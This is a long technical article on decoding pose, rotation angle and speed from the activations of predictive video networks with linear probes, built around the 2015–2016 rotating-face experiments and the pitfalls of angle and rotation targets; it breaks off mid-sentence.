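# Decoding pose and other physical variables from predictive networks to test what they have learned

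## Reading a hidden variable out of a network

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A researcher fixes the weights of a trained network, records its activations on a set of inputs, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a known quantity from those activations. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the quantity can be read from the network. Neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from neurons and call it decoding.

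The method is especially interesting for predictive models, which are networks trained only to predict future or hidden parts of their input. Such a network receives video or sensor readings without labels for an object's position, speed or mass. If a probe can still recover these quantities, the network may have learned something about how the world works, but a good probe score is only the first of several steps needed to show that.

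### From video clips to a fitted probe

Suppose a simulator renders clips of a mug turning about a vertical axis at constant speed. For each clip it picks a mug, a starting angle θ₀ and a speed ω, so the angle at frame t is θ₀ + ωt. Identity, angle and speed all count as physical variables here because they help generate the frames but the network never receives them as labels. The angle is part of the mug's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to a stated frame of reference. In this example, as in many experiments, only the orientation varies. The simulator keeps the true values, which is the main reason so much of this work uses rendered scenes.

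The network receives the frames up to time t and predicts frame t + 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The error may be a difference between pixels or, in a joint-embedding predictive model (JEPA), between learned features. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA in which an encoder turns each frame into a vector z, and a predictor takes the current vector and an action and predicts the next vector. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, plus a term that prevents collapse, in which every frame gets nearly the same vector. Neither the pixel loss nor the feature loss includes θ or ω. Still, a mug that turned ten degrees between the last two frames will turn ten more before the next, so a network whose activations reflect the speed can predict better than one whose activations do not. Lotter, Kreiman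 and Cox (2015) stated this idea in its strongest form in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, an early study with rendered faces, writing that successful prediction "fundamentally requires a robust internal model of the world".

After training, the researcher freezes the network's weights so that the probe's error signal cannot change them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the model without influencing it.

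The representation is the vector of activations at one stated layer and time step, and probe results can vary greatly with the choice of layer and step. A single frame shows the mug's angle but not its speed, so a speed probe applied after one frame should fail however good the network is. For this reason, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, read the starting angle at the second time step and the rotation speed at the third, the earliest steps at which their network could represent each. Many researchers try every layer. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), for example, probes every layer of two large video encoders, averaging the activations over patches of the video. Some reduction of this kind is often unavoidable. For example, the first layers of one image network that Alain and Bengio examined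 have a few million features each, and a single probe on them would take up gigabytes.

The probe then needs its own data, split into a fitting set and a test set, and all the frames of a clip should go into the same set. Suppose clip 17 shows a mug turning at speed 6 in all ten frames. If seven of those frames go into the fitting set and three into the test set, the probe can score well by linking the look of that particular mug to the number 6, without any general way of reading speed. Holding out whole clips prevents this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, split complete episodes 80 to 20, and *PhyLatent* (2026) uses an episode-disjoint split of 70 to 30. *GOLeWM* (2026) instead drew 4,000 single frames from the network's own training set and used 2,800 to fit its probes and 1,200 to test them. Its targets were positions and a block's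 angle, which change from frame to frame, so this problem is probably milder than it would be for a quantity fixed throughout an episode, such as a mass. But the score is still weaker evidence of how well the probe would do on new episodes than a score from a split by episode.

### Ridge regression and R²

For a continuous quantity the usual probe is ridge regression. Let hᵢ be the representation of clip i and yᵢ the true speed. The probe predicts ŷᵢ = w·hᵢ + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with w and b chosen to minimise

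Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the fitting set. The first term is ordinary squared error. The second charges the probe for large weights, and it is there because a representation may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With that many weights and few clips, plain least squares can fit the noise in the fitting set exactly and then fail on new clips. The minimum has a closed form: after subtracting means, w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where the rows of H are the representations. There is no training run that might get stuck, which makes ridge probes cheap and repeatable.

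The researcher chooses λ, preferably using clips that are not used to fit or test the probe. Lotter and colleagues in 2016 fitted on 4,000 sequences, validated on 500 and tested on 1,000. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the network's activations. If one network's activations are ten times smaller than another's, its probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same prediction, and the penalty is a hundred times larger.

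The standard score is the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains on the test set:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Say four test clips have true speeds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The errors are −1, 0, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. The true speeds lie −3, −1, 1 and 3 from their mean of 5, and those squares add up to 20. So R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that answered 5 every time would score 0.

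A probe can also do worse than guessing the mean, which makes R² negative. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), linear probes for the state of a simulated pushing task had an R² of about 0.9 on four working models and −6.14 on a fifth that had collapsed.

Some papers instead report the Pearson correlation r, which is easy to confuse with R². In the mug example, r is about 0.96. Adding 10 to every prediction leaves r unchanged, because correlation ignores a constant offset, but lowers R² to −19.1. When a probe is well calibrated, R² is close to the square of r. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, reports an R² of 0.9977 and a correlation of 0.9988 for one position probe.

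A score also depends on the whole probing procedure, not just the network. In PhyLatent's tests on a robot-and-cube task, the same frozen LeWorldModel encoder gave an R² of 0.27 when the probe had 1% of the fitting data and 0.74 when it had all of it. The LeWorldModel reproduction compared two versions of the network on identical frames under a single protocol. Their position scores differed by only 0.0006 with a linear probe and did not differ with a nonlinear one. The reproduction recommends that researchers state the probe protocol wherever they compare probe values, which seems like a minimum requirement.

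Decoding identity requires a different probe, a classifier, because mugs have no natural order. Mistaking mug 3 for mug 4 is as bad as mistaking it for mug 20, so squared error makes no sense. The classifier Alain and Bengio used computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function. Training adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the true class gets high probability. The score is accuracy or error rate, and the baseline is chance accuracy, which is 4% for 25 equally common mugs.

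Decoding identity also requires a different split from decoding pose. A classifier can only identify a mug it has a class for, so every mug must appear in the fitting set, and the researcher holds out viewpoints instead of objects. An identity score therefore shows whether a classifier can use the representation to recognise a known object from a new angle. A pose score shows whether a decoder can read the angle of a new object, provided the split holds out whole objects.

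### Origins in neuroscience and machine learning

Neuroscientists used linear decoding to study brains before researchers applied it to predictive networks. In work published in 2016, neuroscientists recorded from areas along the macaque ventral stream, the chain of visual regions that supports object recognition, and fitted linear decoders for the position, size and pose of the objects on view. These properties have no bearing on an object's category, yet all of them were easier to decode from inferior temporal cortex, high up in the chain, than from earlier areas. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a later study of the same region, reports that the accuracy of those decoders also tracked the accuracy of human judgements. That study also used cross-validated linear decoders, and found that training on objects raised the readability of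 an object's vertical position by about a fifth.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach in machine learning to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision at about the time it became common for sentences. They attached a linear classifier, or probe, to successive layers of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The probe's error fell almost continuously, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they measured.

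A linear probe can recover a variable more accurately from a later layer, even though that layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code has at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how easily a variable can be read from a representation with a linear function, so a low score does not prove that the variable is absent.

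### Five claims

Suppose a linear probe decodes the mug's speed from a frozen predictive network with an R² of 0.9 on held-out clips. At least five conclusions about the network might follow, each stronger than the last.

1. The variable is readable: a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data.
2. The representation deserves the credit, and not the probe.
3. Training put the variable there.
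4. The network uses the variable to produce its output.
5. The variable belongs to dynamics that match the world's.

The R² establishes that a variable can be read out of the network, but the remaining claims need other evidence. Sometimes the readout is strikingly accurate. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), linear regression on a single block of a video diffusion model recovers a thrown ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99, though training never supervised either quantity.

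When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the network or the probe learned to extract the variable, because the probe is also trained. A large enough probe could estimate the mug's angle from raw pixels, so its success would show only that the network had preserved the information. Restricting the probe to linear functions helps, and so does a control task in which the same probe is trained on arbitrary labels.

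Even a linear probe on a good representation may be reading information that was there before training. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. The input itself can also contain the hidden variable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points to a theorem by Floris Takens. If we record a single number at each step from a system with n hidden dimensions, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smoothly distorted copy of the full hidden state. A network that predicts the next reading and contains such a copy may therefore have done little more than keep its input.

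A probe can decode a variable that the network does not use to make its predictions. Li and colleagues imagine a representation with two parts, where one contains a good model of the world but the rest of the network computes its output only from the other. A probe on the first part would score perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network predicts. To test whether the network uses a variable, researchers intervene on the representation and check whether the output changes as it should, or measure whether the network's forecasts vary with the variable's true value.

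The claim about dynamics concerns how the network carries its own state forward. A speed of 6 might be perfectly readable from a network, and might even affect its output, even though the network's predictions advance the mug by 5 each frame. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider formalize the requirement by calling a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Stepping the representation forward with the learned dynamics must give the same result as letting the world take a step and then encoding what the network observes, and two different states of the world must never share a representation.

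The order reflects ambition rather than strict logic, because a network can use a variable that a linear probe reads poorly. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for drag, which slows a sliding object. Linear probes read drag weakly from the trained models, yet the models' forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on it systematically.

Li and colleagues offer the closest precedent for separating the claims. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. The model is "learned" if no comparably simple function of the raw input would do as well, "emergent" if it cannot be read from the output in the same simple way, and "causal" if it helps determine some aspect of the output. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so their scheme does not cover dynamics.

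Writers have used "internalised" for every one of these claims, sometimes on the basis of probe accuracy alone. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the low error of nonlinear probes that Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, "learns an internalized, accurate-but-imperfect model of the board state". It treats interventions as further evidence that the network's behaviour depends on that model. Tan and colleagues use the word for all of these claims at once, describing it as a central premise of the field that prediction leads representations to "internalize the physics of their environment". Their experiments test separately whether a probe can read a parameter and whether the forecasts depend on it.

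## The rotating-face experiments of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 and 2016 William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox of Harvard University released two studies of networks that learn to predict videos of a turning face. The set-up resembles the mug example, with a rendered face in place of the mug. The researchers decoded the face's shape as well as its angle and speed. The rendering software builds each face from principal components, which are directions in which scanned real faces differ, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. A face's identity is therefore a list of numbers, and a ridge probe can predict each number as it predicts an angle.

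### The Predictive Generative Network

The 2015 network, called the Predictive Generative Network, begins with an encoder, two convolutional layers that turn each frame into a set of features. A recurrent layer of 1,024 units takes in these features frame by frame. After the last frame, a decoder turns the recurrent layer's output into an image, which is the predicted next frame. The recurrent layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM), in which every unit carries a memory cell c from one step to the next:

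c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) tanh(Wₓx(t) + Wₕh(t−1) + b)

h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t))

Here x(t) is the encoder's output and h(t) is the layer's own output. The network recomputes the gates f, i and o at every step, and each lies between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much old memory stays, i sets how much new material enters, and o sets how much of the cell appears in the output. The decoder receives only h, so the 1,024 numbers in h must contain everything that distinguishes one predicted image from another.

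Lotter and colleagues trained the network on 4,000 clips, each showing a different random face turning about its vertical axis. Speeds ranged from 0 to π/6 radians (30 degrees) per frame, and starting angles ranged from −90 to 90 degrees, with 0 facing the camera. The starting angles cover only half a turn, which avoids the problem linear probes have with angles that wrap around. The network received five frames of 150 by 150 pixels and predicted the sixth. They trained the main version on mean squared pixel error.

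For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same videos to reproduce a frame instead of predicting one. This autoencoder received all six frames and had to output the sixth. It could not simply pass the picture through, because a frame has 22,500 pixels and the recurrent layer has 1,024 units. Lotter (2017), in *Prediction as a Rule for Unsupervised Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the decoding scores as r²:

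| Training task | Starting angle | Speed | Face component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next frame | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.877 | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Predict, with an adversarial loss added | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.873 | 0.828 | 0.724 | 0.686 |
| Reconstruct the last frame | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.772 | 0.655 | 0.635 |

The predictive network scored better than the autoencoder on all six variables. The share of variance that the probe left unexplained fell most, proportionally, for the starting angle (from 5.7% to 0.6%) and speed (from 7.3% to 1.4%). For the first face component, it fell only from 16.6% to 12.3%. But the autoencoder still scored 0.927 for speed, even though a network can reproduce the last frame without using the speed. A high score for speed therefore does not by itself show that the training task required information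 about speed.

The score of 0.994 for the starting angle need not mean that the network stored the starting pose. To draw the sixth frame, the decoder needs the face's angle in that frame, not its starting angle. Because the speed is constant, the starting angle equals the sixth-frame angle minus five times the speed, and a linear probe can do that subtraction.

The adversarial version adds a second network that learns to distinguish predicted frames from real ones, and a loss term that favours predictions this network classifies as real. Its predictions showed clear eyes and ears, which training on squared error alone had largely blurred. The decoding scores hardly changed, so how the predictions looked was a poor guide to what a probe could decode.

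Some of the decoding was possible before any training. Lotter and colleagues report an r² of about 0.83 for a regression on the network with random weights, and they expected some such result from earlier work on random networks. They do not name the variable, and neither does the dissertation, which repeats the value. The remark accompanies a plot with points coloured by rotation speed and by the first face component, so it probably refers to one of those. The difference matters because training would have cut the unexplained variance from about 17% to 1.4% for speed, but only to 12% for the face component.

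During training, scores for speed and starting angle rose quickly to their peak. Scores for the face components rose more slowly, and some fell at first while those for speed and angle were improving. The clips' activations also spread out further along the directions that the probes used for speed and the first face component, although the activation vectors did not get longer overall. A growing share of the network's activity therefore varied with quantities used to generate the videos.

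Lotter and colleagues then moved the representation of one face along the direction that the probe had found for a face component, and passed the result to the network's decoder. The decoder produced plausible faces whose cheeks and jaw lines changed in roughly the same way as when the researchers changed that component in the face software. This is an early example of the kind of intervention needed to test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes. However, the researchers judged the match by eye and tested only face shape, not angle or speed.

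Their last test was face recognition. They rendered 50 new faces at 12 angles, trained a linear classifier on the representations of some angles, and tested it on the others. The predictive network did best regardless of how many angles were used to train the classifier. With an intermediate number of training angles, it beat the next best network by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The comparison included the autoencoder from the table, an identical one trained on still clips, two without a recurrent layer, and a network with random weights. The autoencoder in the table has the same architecture as the predictive network and was trained on the same videos, so the training task probably explains the difference between them.

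More recent work suggests that this advantage is not general. Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, trained two identical encoders on videos of a simulated walking figure. One learned to reconstruct pixels, and the other learned to predict learned features of hidden parts of the clip, as a JEPA does. Linear probes for the figure's body orientations, velocities and height had a mean R² of 0.78 on the reconstruction encoder and 0.47 on the predictive encoder.

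The predictive encoder did better on a different measure. Kosova and Croce trained another model to step each representation forward in time and ran it on its own output. Compared with giving the model the true representation at every step, this multiplied the error by an average of 6.5 for the predictive encoder and 8.0 for the autoencoder. The 2015 network predicted pixels, so any visible detail of the face affected its loss, whereas a loss on learned features lets an encoder drop detail. That may explain the reversal, but the scenes and architectures also differ, and Kosova and Croce tested only one small environment.

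### PredNet

PredNet, the 2016 network, is modeled on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory in which higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the errors in those predictions. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, treats PredNet as the first major deep-learning version of the idea, but one that differs from the standard scheme in ways whose effect is unclear.

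PredNet is a stack of layers, numbered from l = 0 at the pixels. Each layer has a target A, a prediction Â of that target, an error E and a recurrent representation R:

A₀(t) = x(t), the current frame

Aₗ(t) = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(Eₗ₋₁(t)))) for l > 0

Âₗ(t) = ReLU(Conv(Rₗ(t)))

Eₗ(t) = [ReLU(Aₗ(t) − Âₗ(t)); ReLU(Âₗ(t) − Aₗ(t))]

Rₗ(t) = ConvLSTM(Eₗ(t−1), Rₗ(t−1), Upsample(Rₗ₊₁(t)))

Conv slides learned filters across its input, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and MaxPool halves the resolution by keeping the largest value in each small patch. ConvLSTM is an LSTM that uses filters instead of full weight matrices. At each time step the network updates R from the top layer down, then computes predictions and errors from the bottom up.

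The error has two parts because ReLU removes negative values. If a pixel has brightness 0.7 and the prediction was 0.5, the two parts are 0.2 and 0. If the prediction was 0.8, they are 0 and 0.1. Their sum is always the absolute error. Only these errors travel upwards, so the target of layer 1 is a filtered version of what layer 0 failed to predict. The training loss is a weighted sum of all the errors,

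L = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ/nₗ) Σ Eₗ(t)

where nₗ is the number of error units in layer l and the last sum runs over those units. The weight λₜ is 0 at the first step, when the network has received nothing to predict from, and 1 afterwards.

This network let Lotter and colleagues use harder videos, in which faces rotated about two axes at once, pan (turning the head to the side) and roll (rotating it within the plane of the image). They trained it on 16,000 sequences of ten frames, each 64 by 64 pixels. In the equations, R at step t depends on the errors from step t − 1, so it reflects one frame at step 2 and two frames at step 3. Lotter and colleagues therefore decoded the starting angle at step 2 and the speed at step 3.

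They fitted the same ridge probes to an untrained copy of the network. The probes could not decode pan speed at all from random weights, but after training they reached an r² above 0.85 in each of the top two layers. This is the clearest effect of training in either study. The earlier network, whose recurrent layer had taken in five frames, had an untrained baseline of 0.83. The two results are compatible, but the difference shows how much an untrained baseline depends on the architecture and the time step.

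The recognition test was also harder than in 2015. It used 25 new faces, each in 56 orientations (7 pan angles by 8 roll angles). The researchers fitted a linear classifier on 1 to 40 orientations per face, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. PredNet did better at every size of fitting set than a standard autoencoder and a Ladder Network, an autoencoder that learns to remove noise from its input. However, those two networks learned from single frames instead of sequences and had different architectures from PredNet, so the result isolates the effect of prediction less well than the 2015 comparison did.

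Finally, Lotter and colleagues moved from rendered faces to real video. They trained PredNet to predict the next frame in about seven hours of driving footage, mostly from highways, and then fitted a linear readout of the car's steering angle. With 1,000 labelled examples, the readout explained 74% of the variance. With 25,000, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees. A network trained directly on steering, with about 396,000 labels, had an error of about 4 square degrees, but it received only one frame at a time, while PredNet received ten.

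Two details weaken the steering result as evidence about motion. The test segments came from the same eleven drives as the fitting data, with only ten frames discarded on either side, so the readout may have relied partly on how a particular road looked. PredNet's representation also gave a reasonable estimate after a single frame, when no motion is visible, so that estimate must rest on the appearance of the scene, perhaps on the bend of the road ahead.

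### Better prediction without better decoding

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet with two settings of the layer weights λₗ. One version counted errors only at the pixel layer, and the other also counted errors in the upper layers, at a tenth of the weight. The pixel-only version predicted the test faces slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0152 compared with 0.0157 for the all-layer version. A conventional encoder-decoder network had an error of 0.0180, and repeating the last frame gave 0.125. But identity was easier to decode from the all-layer version. A probe decoded the first face component better from it, and the face classifier was also more accurate on it.

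Ranking networks by prediction error may therefore give a different order from ranking them by what a probe can read. The gap in prediction error is only about 3%, though, so the result is no evidence that prediction and decoding work against each other. The order was reversed for steering angle, where the pixel-only version gave the better readout. The all-layer version decoded steering angle slightly worse than the conventional encoder-decoder, although it had predicted frames better on other driving footage. Lotter and colleagues conclude only that the layer weights affect what a network learns and that different tasks may favour different weights.

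A decoder may also be able to read identity from a network that does not group objects by identity. In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2020) trained PredNet on short films of moving and rotating 3D objects, as a comparison for their own model, which imitates circuits in the brain. Their model came to group the objects by overall shape, but PredNet did not learn categories beyond the similarities already present in the images. They measured how similar the activity patterns for different objects were in each layer, rather than using probes, because they argue that a decoder can find many features in a high-dimensional representation that the representation does not encode compactly. If they are right, PredNet's representation may not be organised by identity at all, even though face components can be decoded from it.

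### The claim of an implicit object model

Lotter and colleagues argue that a network cannot predict accurately without "at least an implicit model" of the objects in a scene and how they can move. For faces, the dissertation's reasoning is that a turning head reveals parts that no earlier frame showed. To draw those parts, a network has to rely on regularities such as symmetry, lighting and the fact that faces tend to have two eyes and two ears.

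The two studies firmly establish one of the five claims set out earlier, that the variables are readable. Linear probes recovered angle, speed and face shape from clips that the networks had not trained on. This success is probably due mostly to the representation, since a linear probe can compute little by itself, but neither study reports a control task with arbitrary labels. The jump in pan-speed decoding is strong evidence that training put the variables into PredNet's representation. The evidence is weaker for the Predictive Generative Network, given the scores from random weights and from the autoencoder.

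There is little evidence that the networks use the variables. Altering the face representations changed the output appropriately, but nobody tried altering the representation of speed. When the researchers scrambled the order of frames in a driving video, PredNet produced blurry images that mostly resembled the previous frame. Its predictions therefore depend on coherent motion in some form, though not necessarily on the quantity that the probe decoded.

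The results on dynamics are mostly discouraging. PredNet predicts one frame ahead, but it can predict further ahead if it receives its own predictions as input. Lotter and colleagues found that these longer predictions broke down fairly quickly on driving video. Further training on its own output improved the predictions, and their error stayed well below that of repeating the last frame, but the images still became blurry.

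In *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, a critical review first circulated in 2019, Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2020) examined how PredNet makes its predictions. They trained ten versions of it on a collection of 220,000 short clips of hand actions, such as putting something on a table or only pretending to. They reported that PredNet copied the previous frame when the last two frames contained no motion, shifted smoothly moving objects further in the same direction, and blurred regions where the motion could continue in several ways, as with a thumb that might go up or down.

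PredNet copied the previous frame at very high frame rates, where almost nothing moves between frames, and at low ones, where the jumps are too abrupt. It did the same after two steps of running on its own predictions. Rane and colleagues also dispute that PredNet fully implements predictive coding. According to the theory, errors should shrink towards the top of the hierarchy, but in PredNet they grew, and training on the errors of all layers made predictions worse.

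They also tested the features by attaching a classifier for the 174 action labels to the top layer. It was right 28.2% of the time, compared with 51.38% for the best system at the time. This is weaker evidence against the face results than it may seem, because the classifier was trained together with the network instead of on a frozen one, it used only the top layer, and recognising an action is a different problem from reading an angle. The description of how PredNet predicts is a more serious challenge to the face results. A network that shifts image patches along their recent path would need to represent something like speed, which a probe could read, but it would not need a model of a three-dimensional head.

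Later users of PredNet have taken the criticism seriously. *Perceptual distortions in PredNet and quantification of top-down/bottom-up flow* lists the copying and blurring among its own limitations, and suggests that blurring might also explain an earlier report that PredNet reproduces illusory motion. In 2024, *A spatiotemporal style transfer algorithm for dynamic visual stimulus generation* said it was still debated whether PredNet extracts high-level content or merely filters its input for local motion. The face-recognition results are some evidence for high-level content, because a still image contains no motion to filter. But that argument depends on PredNet having outperformed autoencoders that differed from it in more than their training task.

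## Pose, rotation and speed as quantities to decode

The face videos suited linear probes because the starting angles covered only half a turn, every face had an obvious front, and the speed did not depend on the starting angle. Other data often lack these properties. A probe can then score badly on a good representation, or well on one that lacks the variable, purely because of how the researcher defined or sampled the target.

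### Angles that wrap around

The mug looks almost the same at 359° as at 1°, so the two images should have almost the same representation. But the numbers 359 and 1 are far apart, and a probe trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting their average, 180°, which is the opposite direction.

In an idealised case, the representation consists of two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, with θ uniform over the circle. These determine the angle exactly, but the best linear prediction of θ itself, in radians from 0 to 2π, is π − 2 sin θ, which has an R² of 6/π², or 0.61. At θ = 0 this prediction is 180°. If θ is instead uniform over the half turn from −90° to 90°, the best linear prediction from the same two numbers has an R² of 0.99.

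A more powerful probe can shrink the region of bad answers but cannot remove it. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that any continuous function from rotations in a plane to a single number is wrong by 180° somewhere. As the mug turns once around, the true angle grows by 360°, but the probe's output returns to its starting value because the last image is the same as the first. The gap between them therefore changes by 360°, so it must pass through 180° or an equivalent angle. Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so the proof covers most probes.

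The remedy is to fit one ridge probe to sin θ and another to cos θ, and to recover the angle from their outputs ŝ and ĉ:

θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

The function atan2 gives the direction of the point (ĉ, ŝ) from the origin, using the signs of both coordinates to find the right quadrant. The targets for 359° and 1° are now close together, with sines of −0.017 and 0.017 and equal cosines. The ridge penalty tends to shrink both outputs towards zero, but shrinking them by the same factor leaves the direction unchanged. If both outputs are close to zero, the probe has extracted little information about the angle and its estimate is unreliable.

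The error also has to respect the circle. With both angles between 0° and 360°, a suitable measure is

e = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360° − |θ̂ − θ|)

which is 2° for an estimate of 359° when the truth is 1°. If the angles are uniform, a constant guess is wrong by 90° on average, so 90° is the baseline. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) extends the idea to frames with two rotation angles, treating each pair as a point on a torus. Probes on its frozen features decoded the angles of held-out frames with a mean error of 2.7°.

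*ANGLE* (2026) also uses a two-number output to predict the horizontal angle of objects in photographs. It first fine-tunes the image encoders on labelled angles, because training on classification encourages an encoder to ignore rotation. Its errors therefore do not measure what the encoders represented before fine-tuning.

### Symmetric objects

A square block on a table looks the same after a quarter turn, so the angles 10°, 100°, 190° and 280° all produce the same image. The sine and cosine each average to zero over those four angles. If all angles are equally common, a probe can do no better than predict zero for both, and its R² is 0 even if the representation contains everything visible about the block.

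For an object with n-fold symmetry, the researcher should use sin nθ and cos nθ as the targets and divide the recovered angle by n:

θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ) / n

With n = 4, all four of the block's angles become 40°, so identical images have identical targets. The decoded value gives the block's orientation up to a quarter turn, and the largest possible error is 45°. A perfectly round plate has no angle about its axis to decode.

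An object can also be ambiguous from only some viewpoints. When the mug's handle is hidden behind its body, a range of angles looks the same. A single frame then cannot determine the angle, but a network that received earlier frames may still have the information.

### Rotation in three dimensions

It takes at least three numbers to describe the orientation of an object that can turn in any direction. The traditional choice is Euler angles, which specify three successive turns about set axes. These angles wrap around, and at some orientations two of the axes line up, so that many triples describe the same orientation. Quaternions use four numbers, but q and −q stand for the same rotation, and any rule for choosing between them must be discontinuous somewhere.

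No other choice of three or four numbers avoids the problem. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Barnes and colleagues, 2018) calls a representation continuous if its numbers determine the rotation and never jump when the rotation changes slightly. The space of 3D rotations has the same topology as RP³. Topologists had already shown that RP³ fits into five-dimensional Euclidean space but not into four or fewer dimensions, so a continuous representation needs at least five numbers.

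Zhou and colleagues give a version with five numbers and a simpler one with six, which performed as well or better in their tests. The six are the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix. A probe's estimates of these columns, a₁ and a₂, will not be exactly perpendicular or of length 1, so a short calculation turns them into a valid rotation:

b₁ = a₁ / ‖a₁‖

b₂ = (a₂ − (b₁·a₂)b₁) / ‖a₂ − (b₁·a₂)b₁‖

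b₃ = b₁ × b₂

The error is the angle of the single turn that would take the estimated rotation R̂ to the true rotation R:

e = arccos((tr(R̂ᵀR) − 1) / 2)

A random guess is wrong by about 126° on average here, compared with 90° in the plane.

In their simplest test, Zhou and colleagues gave a network a rotation matrix and trained it to output the same rotation in another format. Some errors reached 180° when the format was Euler angles or quaternions, but none exceeded 2° when it used five or six numbers. Xiang and Li ran a similar test on 100 million rotations, and their quaternion network had a mean error of 0.33° but a maximum of 179.9995°. An average can hide this failure almost completely, so the maximum or a high percentile is also worth reporting.

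Symmetry can cause large errors even when a network represents rotation with six numbers. Xiang and Li trained networks to estimate the rotation of a cloud of points that looks the same after a half turn about any of three perpendicular axes. The maximum error was 115.6°, compared with 3.7° for a cloud without symmetry. Every input from the symmetric cloud has four correct answers, and no continuous function can choose among them consistently over all rotations. Giving the network four separate outputs and a classifier to pick one reduced the maximum error to 3.1°.

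Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, avoid regression altogether. They compare an image's frozen features with those of 162 rendered views of the same object, and check whether the views with the most similar features also have the most similar rotations. For a symmetric object, they measure the difference between two rotations as

d(Rₐ, R_b) = minₙ angle(Rₐ, R_b Sₙ)

where the Sₙ are the rotations that leave the object looking the same. The correction is important because the share of symmetric objects in their seven datasets ranges from none to 90%.

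### The frame of reference

If a camera moves 30° around a stationary mug, the mug's angle changes by 30° relative to the camera but not relative to the table. With a fixed camera, the two angles differ only by a constant, so a probe that decodes one will decode the other equally well. The researcher has to move the camera to find out which angle a network represents.

Some frames of reference make the target impossible to decode. *SeeSE3* (2026) reports an R² of −3.36 for decoding the camera's absolute pose in indoor scenes from the frozen features of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Each scan has an arbitrary coordinate system, so the camera's pose in that system cannot be determined from a picture of an unfamiliar room. Most probes for the change in pose between two images had a positive R² on at least some components.

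Frames attached to the object have a similar problem, because someone has to decide which way each object faces. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) recorded rotation relative to a predefined orientation of each 3D model. A probe can apply such a convention to a new object only if the object has a recognisable front, as faces do. For an arbitrary set of objects, the rotation between two views of the same object is a fairer target because it doesn't require defining a front.

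A network's own predictions can also depend on the frame of reference. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video JEPA from Meta and a version of it that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The coordinate axes this version inferred for the actions rotated as the camera moved around the robot, although ideally they would have stayed fixed.

### How position can pass for speed

Unlike pose, speed cannot be read from a single frame. The researcher has to state the units of the target, because a distant car can cross fewer pixels per frame than a nearby toy. The researcher also has to choose between speed and velocity. Suppose a representation contains exactly the horizontal and vertical velocities of a ball, and all directions are equally common. Linear probes for the two velocities score 1, but a linear probe for speed scores 0, because every fast motion to the left is balanced by an equally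 fast motion to the right. Direction of motion is an angle, so the probe should predict its sine and cosine. In large video models, the representation of direction is also ring-shaped.

A more serious problem is that position can reveal speed. In the 2015 face videos, the angle in the fifth frame is

θ₅ = θ₀ + 4ω

where θ₀ is the starting angle. A face that has ended up far round has probably turned fast. With θ₀ uniform over a range of π, its variance is π²/12. With ω uniform from 0 to π/6, its variance is π²/432. A linear regression of speed on the fifth angle alone then has

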